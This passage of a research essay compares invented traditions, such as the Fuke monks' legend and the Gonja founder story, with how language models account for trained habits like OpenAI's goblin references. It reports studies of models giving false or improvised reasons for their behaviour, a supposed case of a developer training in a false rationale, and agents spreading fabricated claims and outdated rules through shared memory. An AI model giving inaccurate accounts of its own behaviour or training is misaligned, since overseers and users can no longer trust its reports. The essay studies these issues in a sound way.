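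We can't compare these explanations with the models' own, because OpenAI's account does not quote any answer from the models about why they mentioned goblins. One commenter on the forum post asked GPT-5.5 about the habit and added that they liked it. The commenter reports that goblins and tiny hats then appeared in every other reply, but does not say what reason the model gave, if any.

### What training leaves in the weights

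There is a general argument that a model could not have known the answer. In its simplest form, a training step replaces the old weights with slightly different ones:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η sets the size of the step. The model keeps the new weights, but it doesn't keep a copy of the old ones or a record of the example that changed them. In reinforcement learning, the score affects the direction and size of the step but normally never appears in the text the model reads. A model can therefore learn to mention goblins without ever receiving the information that a scoring procedure liked them.

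Two different histories could also, in principle, produce the same weights. If the two copies in the two-by-two test ended up identical, they would give the same explanation for their short answers, and it could not be right about the training cause of both. Šekrst makes a similar point with ice cream, since you cannot tell from its sweetness whether someone added the sugar before or after freezing.

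In practice, different training usually produces different weights, which preserve a good deal of information about that training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that researchers can see what a model was fine-tuned on by comparing its activations with those of the original. *Imprint Reader* (2026), which aims to describe changes to a model's weights in plain language, cites earlier work that reconstructed training examples from a network's weights.

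But the model may be unable to use a trace that researchers can read. Comparing activations requires the original model, which a finetuned model cannot access when it answers a question. The introspection adapters are better evidence that a model can use such traces, because they work on the finetuned model alone. Shenoy and colleagues found that even a very small adapter, a single fixed pattern added at one layer, more than doubled the rate of correct reports in one model. They conclude that the model already contained the information and the adapter mainly helped it express that information.

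The adapters mostly reveal what the model does, and sometimes the circumstances in which it does it. Whether the weights also record how the model learned the behaviour is a separate question. A habit learned from a reward might leave a different trace from the same habit learned by copying examples, but none of these studies trained models to report that difference.

### Guessing from what models have read

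A model might still give the right answer without any trace of its own training, by drawing on text about how developers train models. For example, a model could infer from its consistently brief answers that its developers probably penalised length, since developers often do. People do something similar when they attribute a fear of dogs to a bite they can't remember.

A guess based on what usually causes a behaviour is right when the model's training history is typical. Suppose that 80% of unusually brief models became brief because of a penalty on words, and the rest because human raters favoured short answers. If every one of these models attributes its brevity to the penalty, 80% of them will be right. An outsider who knows the statistics could make the same guess and would be wrong about the same 20%. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour in much the same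 way.

Blandfort and Pawar asked models about their behaviour, not its origins, and concluded that models answer questions about themselves from a theory of how AI assistants in general behave. If models know this little about their own tendencies, they are unlikely to know more about the training that produced those tendencies.

A model's guesses about its own training should be least reliable for odd habits. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause of the goblins, so its training text is unlikely to have contained the explanation. At best, it could have guessed that some reward for playful writing had gone wrong. That would have been a very good guess, but many other explanations were plausible, including the programmers' slang.

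Later models may have been trained on OpenAI's account. If one of them attributes its references to goblins to the Nerdy reward, it may be right in the way that a reader of a history book is right about the past. It could also be wrong, for example if OpenAI had removed every trace of the old habit and the new model had picked up goblins from fantasy novels. The published account would make this mistake more likely, because it would be the best-known explanation for an AI model talking about goblins.

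Šekrst argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it says only if the statement refers to that model and depends on the state it reports. Even a correct guess from general knowledge fails the second condition, because the model would have said the same thing if its training had been different. Šekrst applies these conditions equally to trained claims of consciousness and trained denials. They also apply to a model that has learned to say "my training taught me to be brief".

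An experiment could distinguish guessing from access to a trace of training. Researchers would take two copies of a model that learned the same behaviour from different rewards, as in the two-by-two test, and ask each how it was trained. They would also show each copy's answers to an outside model and ask it how that copy was trained. If the copies identified their own training more accurately than the outside model did, they would have to be using information that their answers alone do not reveal.

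## Where the comparison fails: models have no shared community memory

An invented tradition is most secure once a whole community has forgotten where it came from. Goody and Watt explain in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963) how this can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

### Seven sons, then five

The state of Gonja in northern Ghana was made up of several divisions, and the chiefs of some of them took turns ruling the whole country. The Gonja explained this arrangement with a story about their founder, Ndewura Jakpa, who came down from the Niger Bend in search of gold, conquered the local people and made his sons rulers of the divisions. In a version written down around 1900, Jakpa had seven sons, which matched the seven divisions whose chiefs could become ruler. At about that time, two of the seven divisions disappeared. One had supported an invader and became part of its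 neighbour, and British boundary changes eliminated the other. In the next recorded version, Jakpa had five sons, and the founders of the two lost divisions were missing.

Goody and Watt put the interval at sixty years, but they cite field notes from 1956–57, which makes it slightly shorter. The count covers only the sons whose divisions could supply a ruler. Chiefs of the other divisions also claimed descent from Jakpa's sons, but people usually left them out of the story, and their number didn't change.

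This can happen without anyone lying. Someone explaining in 1930 why five chiefs took turns had little reason to mention two more sons, and listeners who heard about five would later tell others about five. The process needs a series of tellers, an audience that learns the story from them, and a present use that determines which parts are worth repeating. Goody and Watt compare it to the way a body maintains a steady state. They also mention customs that slow it down, such as reciting a text in a ritual or employing people whose job is to remember.

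In their other example, the Tiv of Nigeria settled disputes over rights and duties by citing genealogies some twelve generations deep, so British administrators wrote the genealogies down. Forty years later the Tiv said the written lists were wrong, but the officials trusted them. Neither side realised that the genealogies had to keep changing to match the groups whose relations they described.

Goody and Watt thought that written annals force people to see that the past was different from the present. The legend of the flute-playing Fuke monks suggests this is too optimistic, since dictionaries kept printing it after scholars had exposed it as an invention. But writing also made it possible to expose the legend, because the older texts about Puhua survived.

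### Forgetting and never having known

Whoever composed the monks' genealogy knew it was invented, and some Gonja alive in 1900 knew of seven sons, but their successors lost this information. A language model that gives a false reason for a trained habit, such as saying it is being brief "to save your time", may never have had information about the real cause, because the reward behind the habit normally never appeared in any text the model processed.

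This makes the model unlike the forger and more like a monk who joined the sect a century later, never knew the truth and repeated the legend sincerely. But the monk learned the legend from someone, and a historian could in principle trace it back from teacher to teacher to a person who knew the truth. There may be no such person behind a model's explanation. The model may have put it together on the spot from common ideas about why people write briefly, and its developers may not have known the cause either, just as OpenAI did not know for months what caused the goblins.

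A developer could, however, deliberately teach a model a false reason for its behaviour. Suppose a company penalised long answers to cut its computing bill, then trained the model on documents saying that it keeps answers short out of respect for people's time. Someone would have known the real reason, and the model would have learned a false one from a source it could not check. This would be much closer to an invented tradition than any explanation a model improvises. The experiments with preferred cheeses suggest that it would work, since those models repeated the reasons that researchers had taught them.

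### Whether the reason stays the same

Two flute players who know the legend of Puhua will tell roughly the same story because they learned it from the same tradition. A model that makes up its reason has no fixed story to repeat. So if researchers ask a model the same question about one of its habits many times, a reason it learned in training should keep coming back, while an improvised one should vary from run to run.

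The nearest evidence comes from questions of fact. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between consistent errors that a model learned from bad training data and errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right variant of a protein on one run and the wrong one on the next. The paper calls only the second kind of error confabulation. Psychologists use the word more broadly, and a person's false account of her own reasons can be quite stable.

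To find the unstable errors, Farquhar and colleagues ask a model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. We could apply this to reasons. If ten out of ten explanations for a short answer say that it saves the user's time, the entropy is zero, however differently they put it. If four mention time, three say the question was simple and three appeal to clarity, it is about 1.57 bits (using logarithms to base 2). On questions of fact, the measure predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, against 0.69 for a method that treats every change of wording as a difference.

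Answers to open-ended questions seem to vary more than answers to factual ones. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes giving DeepSeek the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between runs was 0.921 for factual questions, such as where the paper appeared, and 0.750 for questions about which data it used. The average over all questions was 0.664. "Why did you answer so briefly?" is an open-ended question, so we should expect the answers to vary considerably unless something keeps them consistent.

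But something other than a taught story might keep a model's explanation stable. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models rated moral cases in healthcare ten times each, and the typical model gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of trials, depending on the question. Those are ratings rather than reasons, but models also repeat themselves when they write freely. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. On average, the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models. If separately trained models produce the same ideas this often, they may also give the same excuse for their behaviour.

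In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier work compared these responses with responses to unrelated requests, which makes any two answers to the same request look alike. After they allowed for this, some similarity remained, but much of the original effect disappeared. The objection makes our problem worse, because there are only so many sensible reasons for giving a short answer, and a model could state the same one every time simply because it is obvious.

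If a model gives the same reason every time, that is weak evidence that the reason came from training. A reason that keeps changing is better evidence that it did not, but it may still be true, because a behaviour can have several causes and the model may mention a different one each time. Models in the hint experiments similarly mentioned the professor's opinion on some attempts but not others.

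Changing the wording of the situation would make the test harder to pass. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how unpleasant they found a task before and after using a tool. The tool's description changed how the situation sounded, but using it left the model's functional state unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 by the next step, and the other three models' ratings fell too. A model that has learned a legend well should keep giving it despite such a change, just as the model with assigned rules kept citing its constitution whether it was choosing cheeses or companies.

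Human legends change too. The monks' decree grew and shrank from copy to copy, and the Gonja dropped two of their founder's sons from their account. But these changes happened from one copyist or generation to the next, whereas a model can give two people incompatible histories of itself in the same afternoon.

### Damaged archives and complete ones

Historians of the Fuke sect have had to work from late copies, other people's complaints and an occasional poem, and they can't test whether the monks would have kept their privileges in the seventeenth century without the forged decree. A model's developer, by contrast, can keep complete records and train the model again with one thing changed.

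Developers do not always make full use of this. OpenAI noticed the goblins in November 2025 but connected them with the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4. It retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This was a sort of experiment, but it changed only what users could select, not the model's training. For later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data.

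The filtering makes it harder to find out later what happened. A company that cleans its data and discards the old version damages its own archive much as a forger would, though with better motives. For people outside the company, a model's past may be as hard to reconstruct as the monks', even though somebody has the documents.

### What one model passes to the next

A model has no elders to learn from, but developers train new models on text that includes descriptions of older ones, so a later model can learn a story about its predecessors and repeat it about itself. Developers also train models on what earlier models wrote, which is probably how the goblins reached GPT-5.5.

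Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case of this in 2025, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it on open models:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and throw away any output that contains anything but numbers.
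3. They fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of these outputs, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes says that it is a cat, although it has seen nothing about cats in its fine-tuning data.

The teacher's prompt contained the cause of its preference, so the teacher could have cited it. The student acquired the preference without the instruction. The practice survived but the reason for it was lost in one generation, a process that took the Gonja decades. However, no story replaced the reason. The student would have to improvise if we asked why it likes cats, but these experiments did not test this.

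Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they trained an adapter of the right size, weakened when the adapter was smaller or larger, and vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student, fine-tuned with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt. When the test prompt identified it as Qwen, it mentioned them in only 0.9%, compared with 8.9% for a model without this training.

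This makes subliminal learning a poor way to hand down a tradition, at least in the open models they tested. They could not rule it out for OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found subliminal learning reliably, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. Ordinary reuse of a model's text seems more important, since the goblins could spread without a hidden signal.

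### Conventions without a story

Models can also form customs by interacting with one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model, play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group.

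Every group nonetheless settled on a single letter. Three of the four models took about 15 rounds of play across the group, and groups of 200 also did so. Luck only partly determined which letter they settled on. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By its third interaction it picked M 56.3% of the time, and the bias kept growing. The bias arose from how agents reacted to different combinations of success and failure, so testing one agent alone would have missed it.

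Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known type of game and acted out the ending they had read about. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they questioned took the game to have two players. The best strategy the models described for that game, sticking with the first letter that works, would have left different pairs using different letters. They also point out that a few agents who kept using another letter could overturn a settled convention, which would be odd if the models were acting out a remembered ending. This is a good answer to the claim that training data determined the outcome, though general knowledge about coordination must have helped the agents play.

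The group in this game does forget, because once everyone has used M for long enough, no agent's five-round record contains Q, and nothing the agents can see shows that the two letters ever competed. When stubborn agents win the group over to Q, the memory of M disappears in the same way. The share of stubborn agents needed to do this ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter.

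The agents in the game, however, don't need to invent a history to justify their choice. The records contain letters and scores but no reasons, and an agent that explained its choice by saying "M has been working" would be right. The Gonja had to justify who was allowed to rule, whereas the choice of M affected only the agents' points.

### Notes that agents leave for one another

Many AI agents now write notes that they or other agents read in later sessions, and these are the closest thing models have to a community memory. The notes can record explanations as well as habits. Researchers have studied them a lot in 2026, mostly to find out whether false or outdated information survives in them.

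In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up small societies of one fabricator and five honest agents. The fabricator promoted one of 540 invented claims, for example that a non-existent thing belonged to a certain category. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a small simulated web. The fabricator published articles there, and any honest agent that accepted the claim published one of its own.

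Without any of this, models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, between 33.7% and 96.0% of honest agents accepted them, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Claude Opus 5 averaged 39.9% and GPT-5.5 50.4%. When the researchers removed the fabricator halfway through a further test on two small models, acceptance changed by at most 0.8 percentage points. The honest agents kept the claim going from their memories and the articles, much as later monks kept up the legend without its author.

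Repetition can make such a claim look better supported than it is. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents a shared store, then had another agent answer questions from the store alone. When the store contained a false belief and nothing to contradict it, 97% to 99% of answers repeated the falsehood. This result is less alarming because the agent had no other source. When the store also contained a true belief, 15% of answers gave only the false version, but this rose to 42% when there were three or more false entries and a single true one.

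Li and colleagues also stopped the agents from reading the store while they worked. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 then proposed about a quarter as many entries, but the number of false entries written hardly changed, from 28 to 27. When the teams could read the store, most of what they added was agreement with existing entries. The Western handbooks that copied their account of the Fuke sect from one missionary's dictionary similarly repeated an existing claim, so counting them would overstate the independent evidence for it.

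These experiments concern false facts, but *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) examines something closer to a practice that has outlived its reason. An agent inherited six short notes, one of which said that a certain discount had driven customers away and that nobody should use it again. A later record had withdrawn that finding. Before making its decision, the agent could look up the records behind two of the six notes. It checked the one about the discount only about a fifth of the time, and in roughly three-quarters of cases it obeyed the outdated prohibition.

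When the experimenter made sure that one of the two look-ups went to the right record, decisions in line with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The agents readily gave up the old rule once they saw the correction, but without that help they mostly didn't look it up. This was partly because they had only two look-ups, since agents allowed four usually did check the note. A one-sentence instruction to prioritise notes that rule something out also solved most of the problem. But the prohibition was not an invented tradition, because it had rested on a real finding and nobody made up a new reason to keep it.

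Agents can pass on ideals as well as facts and rules. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to spread them. In one team of coding agents, enthusiasm for whale conservation spread, and the agents recorded in their memory files a new project to preserve the sounds of whales. Such ideas could persist after an agent's context was wiped, because the agent found them in its files when it restarted. Harmful ideas spread less easily than harmless ones, the more capable models tended to resist them, and a brief warning in the prompt stopped them almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

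So groups of agents can keep repeating a false claim after its author has gone, make it seem to have more witnesses than it does, and follow a rule after the reason for it no longer applies. None of these experiments combined the three by giving agents a habit of their own and a false account of how it began. For instance, a coding agent might leave a note saying that the team avoids a certain library because it once caused a crash, when the agent actually avoids it because it was trained on code that didn't use it. Later agents would inherit both the habit and the story, with no reason to doubt either.

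Such a story might be easier to correct than the legend of Puhua. When Yu and colleagues added refutations to their simulated web, acceptance among agents running on a small Qwen model fell from 84.4% to 57.1%, and when they sent a correction directly to every agent, it fell to 27.8%. General advice to think independently had much less effect. People who run a shared store can also delete a false note, whereas historians cannot delete an error from a printed dictionary. But *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that the deletion would have to reach every copy other agents had made or derived from the note, and researchers rarely test whether it does.
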